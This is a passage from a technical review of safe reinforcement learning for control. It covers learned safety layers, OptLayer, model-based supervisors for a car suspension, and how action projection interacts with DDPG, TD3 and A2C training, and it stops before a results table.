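With several signals, the published rule computes a multiplier for each and applies the correction with the largest one. A multiplier's size depends on its signal's units, so this rule can choose the wrong constraint. Suppose the action is a single push with a raw value of 1. One signal has $g = 1$ and a limit that permits pushes up to 0.5, and another has $g = 0.1$ and a limit that permits pushes up to 0.6. The multipliers are 0.5 and 4, so the rule picks the second signal and executes 0.6, which breaks the first limit. Comparing $\lambda_i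 \lVert g_i \rVert$, the distance the action has to move, would select the right constraint. In the 2018 experiments all signals were distances to walls, so the dependence on units probably had little effect.

Assuming one active constraint is reasonable for an agent among obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest. For a corner, Dalal and colleagues suggest treating the smaller of the two distances to the walls as a single signal. With only one active constraint, the correction takes three lines of code and almost no computing time. It is also differentiable nearly everywhere, which matters for training the actor. But the optimization problem leaves out the motor's limits, so the formula can return an action that the motor cannot deliver.

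### The Ball and Spaceship experiments

Dalal and colleagues added the layer to DDPG in four simulated tasks, two versions each of Ball and Spaceship. In Ball, the agent sets a ball's velocity to keep it close to a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. The ball must stay between 0 and 1 on a line or, in the three-dimensional version, inside the unit cube. In Spaceship, the agent fires thrusters to reach a fixed target without touching a wall. It flies either in a corridor between two parallel walls or in a diamond-shaped arena with four walls. It receives 1,000 points for reaching the target and no reward anywhere else. In all four tasks, breaking a limit ends the episode.

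The alternative to the safety layer was a penalty for coming too close to the boundary, 1 point in Ball and 1,000 in Spaceship. Dalal and colleagues tried six margins between 0.08 and 0.23, with ten random seeds for each. With every margin, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. The best margin differed from task to task, with no pattern that would help a designer choose one.

DDPG with the safety layer had no recorded violations in any task with any of the ten seeds, and it also learned faster. It reached the highest return of the three methods compared in both Ball tasks, and it was the only one that converged in Spaceship. Plain DDPG learned nothing useful there, and the penalty made the returns strongly negative. In a video of training in the corridor, the layer intervenes less often as the policy improves.

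Part of this gain comes from the rules of the tasks. A spaceship that hits a wall goes back to the start and has to search for the only reward again, whereas a ship with the layer can wander until it reaches the target. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021), three agents had to reach their targets without colliding. Without a layer they collided more than 20 times per episode, so a collision did not end the episode. Rewards rose about equally fast with and without the layer.

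### How much the zero proves

The violation counts come from evaluation episodes, one after each training episode. DDPG is usually evaluated without exploration noise, so these episodes are an easier test than the training episodes between them. The counts also exclude the 1,000 random episodes used to fit the model, which could end in violations too. On a real plant, existing logs would have to replace those random episodes.

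The layer also enforced tighter limits than those used to count violations. In Ball, it began correcting once the ball left the region from 0.1 to 0.9, but a violation was recorded only if the ball left the region from 0 to 1. In Spaceship, the gap between the two limits was 0.05 in a corridor of width 1. The signal could therefore exceed the layer's limit many times without a recorded violation.

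A system with inertia needs this gap. With $g = 0.005$, a layer on the cart would not change the push until the cart was within 5 mm of the layer's limit, and just past the limit it would brake as hard as the motor allows. If that limit lies 5 cm before the wall, full braking can stop the cart in time only from speeds below about 0.3 m/s. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that inertia calls for "reasonable slack" in the limits, but they give no rule for calculating it. In Ball, slack is easier to choose because the agent sets the velocity directly and can turn the ball around with one action.

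A later experiment on the same four tasks gave much worse results. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, fitted the same linear model to transitions from a random agent and projected every unsafe action. They counted the share of training episodes that ended in a violation, again with ten seeds. Their own method trains a generative network to output actions that the linear model predicts to be safe, and projects only the outputs it predicts to be unsafe.

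| Task | Dalal and colleagues, DDPG with layer | Brahmanage and colleagues, DDPG with projection | SAC with projection | SAC with generative network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, one dimension | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ball, three dimensions | 0 | 16% | 23% | 0.4% |
| Spaceship, corridor | 0 | 54% | 24% | 12% |
| Spaceship, arena | 0 | 52% | 14% | 11% |

The first column counts evaluation episodes and the others count training episodes, so the figures are not directly comparable. The implementations also differ, and a different safety margin could account for much of the gap. Results vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points for DDPG in both Spaceship tasks. Still, the pattern fits the theory. Every method is safe in the task where one action can reverse the motion along a single line, and no method avoids violations in the tasks with thrusters. Brahmanage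 and colleagues point out that a projection based on a linear approximation can still return an unsafe action. The zero violations reported in 2018 are therefore best read as a result for particular tasks and safety margins, not as evidence that the linear model alone keeps a system within its limits.

### OptLayer and constraints written by hand

A designer who knows the machine well can write the constraints down instead of learning them. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, did this for an industrial robot arm with six joints. Their action $x$ is the change in the joint angles $\theta$ over one step, so the limits on the angles become

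$$\theta_{\min} - \theta \;\le\; x \;\le\; \theta_{\max} - \theta$$

Limits on speed also become linear inequalities in $x$, as do limits on torque, through the arm's equations of motion. A program can read the necessary numbers from the description file that many manufacturers supply with a robot.

For collisions, OptLayer limits how fast the distance $d$ between a part of the arm and an obstacle may shrink:

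$$\dot d \;\ge\; -\xi\,\frac{d - d_m}{d_M - d_m}$$

The rule applies once the distance $d$ falls below $d_M$. The maximum speed at which the gap may close is $\xi$ at $d_M$, half that midway between $d_M$ and the minimum distance $d_m$, and zero at $d_m$. If the arm is closer than $d_m$, it must move away. The rule resembles a barrier function and makes the arm slow down early, which the learned model of 2018 cannot do.

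The arm had 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. Several can be active at once, and no simple formula covers that case, so OptLayer solves the full quadratic program with an interior-point method, which approaches the solution by solving a series of linear systems. About five iterations were usually enough, but Pham and colleagues always ran ten because a fixed number lets the computer solve many problems in parallel. The layer lengthened each time step of the simulation from 60 to 64 milliseconds.

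Pham and colleagues trained the arm with TRPO, a method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Over 7,000 simulated episodes, the arm never collided while the layer was on. They then trained a real arm for six hours to reach a fixed target next to a cake, and it never touched the cake. These results depend on correct constraints. They mention that these are hard to write when the dynamics are uncertain, and that avoiding an obstacle depends on how accurately the camera locates it.

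### The linear model in later work

The two approaches combine easily, since a numerical solver can also handle constraints learned from data. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues kept the linear model for their three agents but dropped the assumption of one active constraint, because agents that constrain each other nearly always have several. They also let the solver exceed a limit by an amount $\epsilon_i \ge 0$ at a high price:

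$$\min_{a,\,\epsilon} \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \rho \sum_i \epsilon_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a \le C_i + \epsilon_i$$

If $\rho$ is large enough, the solution is the same as before whenever a safe action exists. When none exists, the solver still returns an action that keeps the excess small. Under normal conditions, the agents had no collisions with or without this change. With random disturbances, the strict version found no solution at some point in 57% of the episodes and reduced collisions by 42%, while the softened version reduced them by 98%.

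The linear model suits systems that respond immediately. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025) applies it to batteries and buildings on a simulated power network with 33 connection points. Voltage there depends directly on the power each building draws at that moment, so inertia plays no part. A linear regression explained 99.3% of the variation in voltage. With the safety layer, there were no voltage violations in 1,000 training episodes or in a week of testing, while two penalty-based methods had one and three violations in the test. The method was meant to work without a model of the network, but its training data came from power-flow calculations, which need one. For the result to carry over, real measurements would have to be about as varied and accurate as that data.

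As published, both algorithms add exploration noise after the projection. No later step checks the noise, so the executed action can be unsafe even if the linear model is perfect.

Results in traffic are less encouraging. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the layer as a baseline on a simulated car at junctions without traffic lights. Collisions and other violations ended 22.5% of test episodes with the layer and 21.1% with plain SAC. In denser traffic, the figures were 36.1% and 35.3%. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the linear approximation. The differences are much smaller than the standard deviations, which range from 11 to 20 points, so the results show only that the layer did not help.

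Part of the difficulty may be that a changing policy reaches states the old data does not cover. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software package for comparing safe driving methods, therefore trains the linear model together with the policy. This keeps the model up to date, but the model is still inaccurate when the car starts to drive.

The closed-form projection has outlived the model it was made for. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, use it on a four-legged robot that finds its way with a laser scanner. At each step, a program simulates the robot slowing to a stop and checks 20 moments of this manoeuvre against 120 scanner readings, which gives 2,400 safety margins $m_i$. A smooth minimum merges these with the robot's other limits into one number:

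$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \sum_i e^{-\kappa m_i}$$

This number is never greater than the smallest margin, so if it is at least zero, every margin is too. A larger $\kappa$ brings it closer to the smallest margin. The robot then has a single constraint, so the 2018 assumption holds by construction. The inequality inside the formula now comes from a model of how the robot stops. Cinun and Hu prove safety only for that model, with continuous correction and the stopping manoeuvre checked at the sampled moments.

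## A supervisor built from a model of the system

The learned safety layer predicts only one step ahead. A *supervisor* with a model of the system can check before each action whether later actions could still keep the system within its limits. Li, Chu and Kalabić (2019), in *Dynamics-Enabled Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one around DDPG for a car's active suspension. Their earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), described a first version for a car that follows another car while saving fuel. That version used a set computed from a model to restrict exploration, and the agent learned the limits from a penalty for each correction, so the supervisor gradually faded out. The 2019 version has a less conservative safe set and a new way to choose the replacement action.

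### The suspension and its admissible plans

An active suspension has a motor between the wheel and the car's body, in addition to the usual spring and damper. The model covers one wheel and a quarter of the body. Its state is the suspension's travel, the tyre's deflection and the vertical speeds of the body and wheel. The travel, the deflection, the motor's force and the body's vertical acceleration all have limits. The acceleration should also be as small as possible for the passengers' comfort.

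A conventional linear controller already runs the motor, and DDPG learns only an adjustment to its force. When the adjustment is zero, this *nominal controller* alone determines the force. The nominal controller must stabilize the suspension, because the safe set relies on it.

The supervisor evaluates an action by the plans that could follow it. A plan applies the adjustment $a$ now, then $N-1$ further adjustments, written together as $U$, and from then on leaves the suspension to the nominal controller. The set $\mathcal{P}^\beta$ contains every combination $(s, a, U)$ for which the model predicts that all limits hold at every future step. This is the maximal output-admissible set again, with the planned adjustments treated as part of the state. The designer computes it in advance as a polyhedron.

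The prediction has to allow for the road, and Li, Chu and Kalabić treat ordinary roughness separately from potholes and bumps. For roughness, they tighten the limits by a margin that covers the prediction error with probability $\beta$. For potholes and bumps, they assume the worst possible jump, up to a maximum size, during the next few steps and no jump after that.

Both choices weaken the guarantee. The probability $\beta$ applies to each predicted moment separately, and the paper gives no value for it. If $\beta$ were 0.99 and the errors at different moments were independent, the chance of 500 steps without a larger error would be below 1%. A larger error breaks a limit only when the suspension is already close to it, so violations would be much rarer than such errors, but the set does not rule them out.

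The assumption about jumps also undermines recursive feasibility. Each plan accounts for jumps only in the next few steps, so one step later the supervisor has to allow for a jump that the earlier plan left out. Li, Chu and Kalabić concede that in theory this "does not make sense", but they expect it to work in practice if jumps are rare enough that the effect of one dies away before the next.

### One step of training

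At each time step, the algorithm does the following:

1. The actor outputs an adjustment. DDPG adds exploration noise and clips the sum to the permitted range, which gives the raw action $a$.
2. The supervisor looks for the admissible plan that starts with $a$ and needs the least further adjustment:
$$E(s,a) = \min_U \lVert U \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (s, a, U) \in \mathcal{P}^\beta$$
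3. If such a plan exists, the motor receives $a$ unchanged. If none exists, the supervisor draws a replacement $\tilde a$ from the admissible actions.
4. The suspension moves to the next state $s'$.
5. The algorithm stores the executed transition, with the action the motor received.
6. If the supervisor replaced $a$, the algorithm also stores an invented transition $(s, a, -G, s')$, in which the rejected action earns a large penalty $G$.
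7. DDPG updates its networks from the replay buffer as usual.

The search in step 2 is a linear program. To minimise $\lVert U \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the planned adjustments, the program can replace each $|u_i|$ with a bound $z_i$ that satisfies $-z_i \le u_i \le z_i$ and minimise the sum of the bounds. The supervisor tests the action after DDPG has added the noise, so it also catches unsafe exploration, which the published algorithms with a learned layer can let through.

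### The three parts of the reward

The reward combines the comfort cost $c$, the effort $E$ and the penalty $G$:

$$r = \begin{cases} -c(s) - \alpha\, E(s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ is admissible} \\ -G & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The effort $E$ is the smallest total adjustment to the nominal controller's actions that will keep the system safe after the current action. It is zero when the nominal controller can do this without adjustment.

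In the cart example, suppose a nominal controller brakes at half strength until the cart stops, and the learner can increase this to full strength. At 0.7 m and 0.5 m/s, the nominal controller stops the cart at 0.95 m, so $E = 0$. At 0.8 m and the same speed, it would stop the cart at 1.05 m, beyond the wall. The learner's later adjustments must then add up to about 0.66 if it adds nothing in this step, but only 0.07 if it brakes fully in this step.

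The effort term therefore penalizes postponing braking and gives the critic a gradual signal while every action is still safe. The penalty $G$, however, is 100 for any action outside the admissible set, no matter how far outside it is.

When the supervisor replaces an action with $\tilde a$, the executed transition needs the reward for $\tilde a$, which requires a second linear program to find $E(s, \tilde a)$. Using the raw action's reward instead would apply the penalty to the safe replacement as well.

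### A random safe action instead of the nearest

Li, Chu and Kalabić write that the supervisor projects an unsafe action to the closest safe one, but their equations describe *hit-and-run sampling*, which draws a random point from a polyhedron. Starting from any admissible plan for the current state, the procedure picks a random direction, finds where a line in that direction leaves the polyhedron, and moves a random fraction of the way there. It repeats these steps a fixed number of times, then executes the first adjustment of the final plan. The procedure does not take into account how close this action is to the raw action.

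When the cart is at 0.8 m and moving at 0.5 m/s, pushes from −1 to about 0.44 are safe. A projection always changes a raw push of 0.9 to about 0.44, the nearest safe value, while a random safe replacement could be 0.3 or −0.8.

Every point the procedure visits is admissible because the polyhedron is convex, but the points may not be evenly spread. Standard hit-and-run draws from the whole line through the current point, and its samples approach a uniform distribution. The printed equations draw only from one side of the point, which makes samples collect towards the edges. Even a uniform distribution over plans would favour first actions that leave many ways to continue.

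*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) accordingly classifies the suspension study as action replacement, not projection. It compares the two approaches on a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave a higher average reward than projection, and actions needed correcting much less often.

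Projection moves unsafe actions to the edge of the safe action set, and in these tests several such actions in a row often left very few safe actions for the next step. Small numerical errors could also leave the solver without a solution. Random replacement, however, discards whatever was good about the raw action.

### Why the algorithm invents a transition

With the supervisor on, the motor never receives an action that the supervisor has rejected. If the buffer held only executed transitions, the critic would have no data about rejected actions and would have to extrapolate their values from safe ones. The actor follows the slope of these estimates, so it could move further into the unsafe region without any correction from experience. This matters because Li, Chu and Kalabić wanted a policy that is safe without the supervisor. The critic learns from the invented transition that the rejected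 action is bad, without the motor having to execute it.

Its weakness is the next state. The suspension reached $s'$ because of $\tilde a$, but the algorithm records $s'$ as the result of $a$. As a description of the suspension together with its supervisor, this is correct, since proposing $a$ did lead to $s'$. Without the supervisor, $a$ would have led somewhere else, possibly past a limit. The critic's target for the invented transition is

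$$y = -G + \gamma\, Q'\big(s', \mu'(s')\big)$$

so it includes the value of a state that $a$ alone would not have reached.

In the suspension task, this error is probably small once the actor behaves reasonably. The agents' test returns were around −20 over 500 steps, or −0.04 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a typical state then has a value of about −4, and the target is about −104 for any ordinary state $s'$. The error is larger early in training, when the actor may also propose an unsafe action in $s'$, which adds a second penalty to the target. If the actor proposed unsafe actions everywhere, the estimates could fall towards $-G/(1-\gamma)$, or −10,000.

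A designer could avoid this by treating the invented transition as the end of an episode, which makes the target $-G$. That value must then be lower than any return the agent could get by continuing safely, or the agent could learn to prefer an unsafe action.

Krasowski and colleagues also tested using two transitions for each rejected action, one with the safe action and one with the raw action and a penalty. This lowered performance when combined with random replacement. A single transition with the raw action and a penalty worked best. They suspect that replacement actions differ too much from what the policy would have done. They saw the effect mainly with PPO, which, unlike DDPG, assumes that its data come from the current policy. With TD3, a close relative of DDPG, the final mean reward on a pendulum task was between −0.07 and −0.09 whichever transitions they stored. Their results are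 therefore only weak evidence against the invented transition in DDPG.

### Results on the simulated suspension

Potholes and bumps made it hard to train a single agent. An agent learns how often these jumps occur on average, but violations tend to happen when several come close together. Li, Chu and Kalabić therefore trained two agents. The performance-oriented agent had a low weight on effort ($\alpha = 0.2$) and could adjust the force by up to 2 units either way. The cautious agent had a higher weight ($\alpha = 0.5$) and could adjust the force by up to 1 unit either way, and its state included a signal that a jump had just occurred. A third controller used the cautious agent after a jump and the performance-oriented agent the rest of the time.

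Training lasted 100 episodes of 500 steps. After every five, the researchers switched the supervisor off and tested the policy itself in five episodes. The performance-oriented agent's return rose from −24 to −16 over the course of training, and it had no violations in the tests after episode 20. The cautious agent had none in any test, but its return barely improved. Five episodes are too few to reveal a violation rate of about 2%, and the final evaluation over 500 episodes did find one:

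| Controller | Violation rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-oriented agent | 1.9% | −16.04 |
| Cautious agent | 0.0% | −24.01 |
| Combination | 0.0% | −23.14 |
| Nominal controller | 1.8% | −23.61 |

The performance-oriented agent improved the return by about a third over the nominal controller and broke the limits about as often. (A rate of 1.9% would be 9.5 episodes out of 500, so the violation rates may not be simple shares of episodes.) The combination had no violations but kept only about 6% of that improvement. The averages leave out all episodes with a violation, so they do not account for losses from failure.

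These violation rates measure the policies and the nominal controller, not the supervisor. Li, Chu and Kalabić state that no violations occurred during training, when the supervisor was on, but they report counts only for the tests. The lack of violations during training does not depend on convergence. The cautious agent's weights converged smoothly, but the performance-oriented agent's weights had trouble settling, and they think the jumps may be why.

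All of this took place in simulation. The limits come partly from a real laboratory rig, but Li, Chu and Kalabić left tests on it to future work. The simulated suspension apparently followed the same linear equations as the supervisor's model, so the experiment does not show how well the supervisor works when its model is wrong.

### What the designer has to know

The supervisor needs much more prior knowledge than the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, and can do more with it.

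| | Learned safety layer (2018) | Suspension supervisor (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Logged single steps | A linear model |
| Disturbances | A safety margin chosen by hand | Size of the roughness, size and length of jumps |
| Existing controller | Not needed | Must stabilise the system |
| How far it looks ahead | One step | Until the nominal controller can manage alone |
| Limits of the motor | Left out | Included |
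| Work at each step | A short formula | A linear program, plus sampling after a rejection |

The nominal controller lets the supervisor predict further ahead, which matters most for systems with inertia. Li, Chu and Kalabić include this controller in the calculation from the start. Dalal and colleagues also expect a real plant to have a conservative controller in reserve, but theirs takes over after a warning of unsafe operation.

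However, a linear model describes many machines poorly outside a narrow operating range, and the supervisor's predictions are no more accurate than its model.

### What later supervisors changed

An early improvement removed the need for a fixed stabilising controller. The robust action governor, developed by a different team, Li and colleagues, acts directly on the controller's output, so the learner can replace the low-level controller instead of only adjusting it. The governor also uses the same disturbance bound at every future step, which restores recursive feasibility. It executes the nearest safe action instead of a random one.

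In the car-following task, the car had to stay between 1 and 2 seconds behind the one in front. The initial policy aimed for 2.5 seconds, outside the limits. In 20 training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning broke the limits often at first and occasionally after training, while the version with the governor never did. Each correction took about 30 milliseconds, well within the half second between control actions.

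With this governor, the algorithm stores the raw action with the reward from the executed action and adds no penalty or second transition, so the agent's training data does not record the correction. This may help the agent explore, but it also gives the agent little incentive to become safe on its own, so the governor stays on after training. In their 2022 extension, Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because the policy can keep adapting as parts age or become damaged.

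Fang and colleagues brought the penalty back in a graded form. Their algorithm stores one transition, with the raw action $a$, the real next state and the reward

$$\tilde r = r - M\,\lVert a - a_{\text{exec}} \rVert$$

where $a_{\text{exec}}$ is the executed action and $M$ a large constant. A small correction costs little and a large one costs more, so the penalty has a slope that leads back towards the safe actions, which the constant $G$ lacks.

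Bo and colleagues ran the first part of training in a model of the system. The agent starts only from states inside a control invariant set, and whenever it leaves the set, the program records a low reward and returns it to its previous state. The agent can thus try unsafe actions and see the results the model predicts, so no transition has to be invented. On the real process, a supervisor predicts the next state. If that state lies outside the set, the supervisor retrains the agent and corrects the action. So far, they have applied the method to a simulated chemical reactor.

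*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) uses two critics where Li, Chu and Kalabić used one. The first estimates the task's return from the safe action, and the second estimates the penalty from the raw, unsafe action. This keeps the penalty from distorting the estimate of the task's return, but the designer still has to choose the penalty's weight. In two of the four test tasks, learning was stable with every weight. A quadrotor needed a high weight, and a navigation task with an obstacle between start and goal converged best with a low one.

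## Joining the correction to the actor-critic update

DDPG's equations are written for a system that receives the actor's output plus exploration noise, unchanged. A correction changes that action, so the designer has to decide four things: where to add the noise, which action to store in the replay buffer, whether to correct the next action in the critic's target, and whether the actor's gradient passes through the correction. Only the first decision affects whether the executed action is safe. The other three affect how fast the policy improves, and sometimes whether it improves.

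### Noise first, then the correction

Let $P(s, \hat a)$ be the correction, which turns the raw action $\hat a$ into the executed action $a^*$. The noise belongs inside it:

$$\hat a_t = \mu(s_t) + \mathcal{N}_t, \qquad a^*_t = P(s_t, \hat a_t)$$

Some published safety layers add the noise after the projection, so nothing checks the noisy action. When the cart is at 0.8 m and moving at 0.5 m/s, the largest safe push is about 0.44. If the actor outputs 0.9, the projection returns 0.44, and noise of 0.1 then raises it to 0.54. Even with full braking from the next step on, the cart would stop 6 mm beyond the wall. Symmetric noise around an action at the edge of the safe range makes the action unsafe about half the time.

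Designers who prefer to centre the noise on a safe action can project the actor's output, add the noise and project again. The second projection makes the final action safe.

If the critic is defined only on safe actions, the projection must also come after TD3 adds noise to the target action. The target action is never executed, so a mistake here distorts the critic's estimates but does not endanger the plant.

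### Which action to store

Pham and colleagues compared several ways to train their simulated robot arm with the same projection. The arm reached an average reward of 700 after 4,950 episodes when it learned from the raw actions, but it never learned to reach the target from the executed actions alone. The fastest method made two updates, first from the raw actions with a penalty for violating the constraints, then from the executed actions without the penalty. It reached the same reward in 3,250 episodes, compared with 5,350 for training without projection. The arm never collided while the projection was on, even when it failed to learn the task.

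Pham and colleagues suspect that the executed actions were too far from anything the policy would have chosen. They used TRPO, which assumes that its data come from the current policy. DDPG does not make this assumption, so it can train a critic on executed actions, but then the actor's update has to change as well.

A common mistake is to store the executed action and leave the rest of DDPG unchanged. The critic then learns only from safe actions, but the actor's update still uses the critic's slope at the raw action $\mu(s)$, where there may be no data. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura et al., 2023) measures how much this mistake harms TD3 on simulated robots. Its constraints limit quantities such as joint torque and power, not the state, but the actor-critic update is the same.

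On a two-legged walker with a power limit, the mismatched version scored 1,479 points, compared with 4,460 when the buffer held raw actions. With a different pair of limits, it scored 856, compared with 3,959. On a one-legged hopper with a power limit, the mismatch made little difference. Some earlier papers had used the mismatched version as their baseline, which probably made their methods look better than they were.

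### Two consistent arrangements

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, final version March 2026) compares two ways to avoid the mismatch.

In the *environment arrangement*, the correction counts as part of the system the agent learns to control. The buffer holds the raw action. The critic $Q_E(s, \hat a)$ estimates the return when the actor proposes $\hat a$ and the correction is then applied. The target and the actor's gradient are the same as in ordinary DDPG, with the critic's slope $\nabla_{\hat a} Q_E(s, \hat a)$ taken at the actor's output, $\hat a = \mu(s)$.

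In the *policy arrangement*, the correction is the last layer of the policy. The buffer holds the executed action, and the critic $Q_P(s, a^*)$ estimates the return after the system *receives* $a^*$. The target must therefore use a corrected next action, and the chain rule adds a factor to the gradient:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_P'\big(s', P(s', \mu'(s'))\big)$$

$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_\phi\,\mu(s_i)\; M(s_i)\; \nabla_a Q_P(s_i, a)\Big|_{a = P(s_i, \mu(s_i))}$$

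The matrix $M$ is the Jacobian of the projection, which describes how each component of the executed action changes with each component of the raw one. Cinun and Hu use this arrangement with SAC for their four-legged robot. They correct the next action in the target without passing gradients through that step, but they pass the actor's gradient through the projection.

A designer could also leave $M$ out, which treats the projection as if it changed nothing. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, proved that the resulting gradient is biased in general. They derived the correct $M$ for constraints of any shape that meet standard regularity conditions, and extended the result to supervisors that solve a predictive control problem at each step.

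In theory, both arrangements can reach the same best return. An actor in the environment arrangement can propose the same actions as any safe policy, and it will earn the same return because the projection leaves safe actions unchanged. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best returns are equal, but add that this result offers little practical guidance, since training with continuous actions rarely finds the optimum.

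For one class of algorithms, even the individual updates are identical. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) draws its actions from a probability distribution $\pi$ and makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected. With a projection, this becomes difficult to write down. If the distribution is centred on the edge of the safe range, about half of all draws lead to the same executed action, so the executed actions have no ordinary probability density. Gros and colleagues showed that the correct gradient combines the probability of the raw action with the advantage $A$ of the executed one:

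$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi(\hat a \mid s)\; A(s, a^*)\big]$$

Their proof replaces the projection with a smooth, invertible approximation. The factor by which the approximation stretches the distribution does not depend on the policy's weights, so it drops out of the gradient. The approximation can then approach the true projection. The result may also help explain why Pham and colleagues' arm learned nothing from executed actions alone, since that update used the probability of the wrong action.

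A2C estimates the advantage from rewards and a critic $V(s)$ that takes only the state as input. Neither depends on whether the raw or the executed action is stored. Two runs with the same starting weights and random draws therefore remain identical even if they store different actions.

### How the projection blocks the gradient

For DDPG and TD3 the arrangements do differ, because of an effect that Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*, in which the projection maps many raw actions to the same executed action. In the safety layer's example, with $g = (0.3,\ 0.1)$, the raw action $(1,\ 0)$ became $(0.4,\ -0.2)$. The raw actions $(0.7,\ -0.1)$ and $(1.3,\ 0.1)$ also become $(0.4,\ -0.2)$, as does every other point on the ray from $(0.4,\ -0.2)$ in the direction of $g$. All of them produce the same next state and reward.

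The Jacobian shows what this does to the policy arrangement. When one constraint is active, differentiating the safety layer's closed-form correction with respect to $\hat a$ gives

$$M = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.3 \\ -0.3 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is −3 times the first, so the matrix has rank one. It maps $g$ to zero and leaves $(1,\ -3)$, the direction along the edge of the safe set, unchanged. The actor can therefore move its raw action along the edge but not towards it.

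Suppose the critic estimates that the return would rise if the first component fell, so the critic's slope is $(-1,\ 0)$. The update direction becomes $(-0.1,\ 0.3)$, and the raw action stays as far outside the safe set as before. If the slope is $(-0.3,\ -0.1)$, which points straight into the safe set, the update is zero, even though a better safe action exists.

When the action has only one component, the correction removes the entire gradient. If the cart's actor outputs 0.9 where the limit is 0.44, $M$ is zero and this state contributes nothing to the update. The output for this state can then change only through updates from other states, which share the same network. The same happens with two components at a corner of the safe set, where two constraints are active. Researchers call this the *zero-gradient problem*.

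In the environment arrangement, the projection does not appear in the gradient, but aliasing affects the critic. Every raw action on the ray leads to the same outcome, so the true $Q_E$ is constant along it. For the cart in that state, it is flat from 0.44 to 1, so the gradient from a perfect critic would not move the actor from 0.9 toward 0.5.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate both effects with a quadrotor frozen in one state. They fitted a critic to random actions and then let the actor take 50 gradient steps. Without correction, the action reached the optimum, which was safe. In the environment arrangement, it stopped at an unsafe action whose projection was not optimal. In the policy arrangement, it did not move towards the safe set, so it also missed the optimum.

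In a full training run, the flat critic usually does less harm than the projection's Jacobian. A neural network only approximates the flat region, so its gradient there may still point back to the safe actions. The Jacobian removes the gradient along $g$ exactly, however good the critic is.

The approximation can also err in the other direction. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) warns that aliasing lets actor-critic methods overvalue unsafe proposals, because the filter has corrected their consequences. Its policy therefore learns only from executed actions. The critic evaluates only actions in the buffer, and the policy learns to imitate them, giving more weight to those that did better than expected and to those where the filter intervened. Unlike TRPO, this training does not need data from the current policy, but the policy cannot directly discover a good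 action that is missing from the buffer.

### Three remedies

The most common remedy in the environment arrangement is a graded penalty like that of Fang and colleagues, often with the distance squared:

$$\tilde r = r - w\,\lVert \hat a - a^* \rVert^2$$

For the raw action $(1,\ 0)$, the correction is $(0.6,\ 0.2)$ and the penalty is $0.4w$. With this penalty, the critic is no longer flat outside the safe set. The critic also adds up later penalties, so it assigns higher values to actions that avoid later corrections.

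However, the penalty changes the task. If the best safe action lies on the edge of the safe set, exploration noise alone will trigger corrections there, and a large $w$ can push the policy away from that action. In the policy arrangement, the penalty cannot restore the missing direction, because $M$ removes it from the critic's slope, whatever that slope is.

The policy arrangement needs an extra term that bypasses $M$. One option is a *per-sample distance loss*, which adds $w\,\lVert \mu(s) - P(s, \mu(s)) \rVert^2$ to the actor's loss. It takes little compute and needs no extra network, but it penalises only the current correction, not later ones. Its gradient also shrinks to zero as the raw action approaches the edge of the allowed set, so the action can stay just outside, where $M$ still blocks the gradient that would move it inside.

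The second option is the separate critic for penalties that Markgraf and colleagues proposed, called a *penalty critic*. It estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties, and the actor follows

$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_\phi\,\mu(s_i)\,\Big[ M(s_i)\,\nabla_a Q_P(s_i, a^*) - \nabla_{\hat a} Q_{\text{pen}}(s_i, \hat a) \Big]$$

A safe action now can still lead to corrections later, so $Q_{\text{pen}}$ can also have a nonzero gradient inside the safe set and can move the policy into the interior. The buffer has to store both the raw and the executed action.

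All three remedies depend on the weight $w$. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) criticises such weighted sums because the right weight differs from problem to problem. Its method handles safety by training the policy to reproduce projected actions, but it learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, so its training does not involve a changing critic.

Neural Frank–Wolfe policy optimisation avoids the Jacobian by using the critic's gradient to find a better safe action and then training the actor to output it. In the benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues, it achieved the highest returns of the TD3 variants on a simple robot arm under most of the constraints, but had no clear advantage on the other robots. It was also slow with large minibatches.

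### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements with TD3 and A2C on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point robot around obstacles, and controlling a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times and tried four weights for each remedy. The table gives the mean test returns with TD3, using the best weight for each remedy (higher is better).

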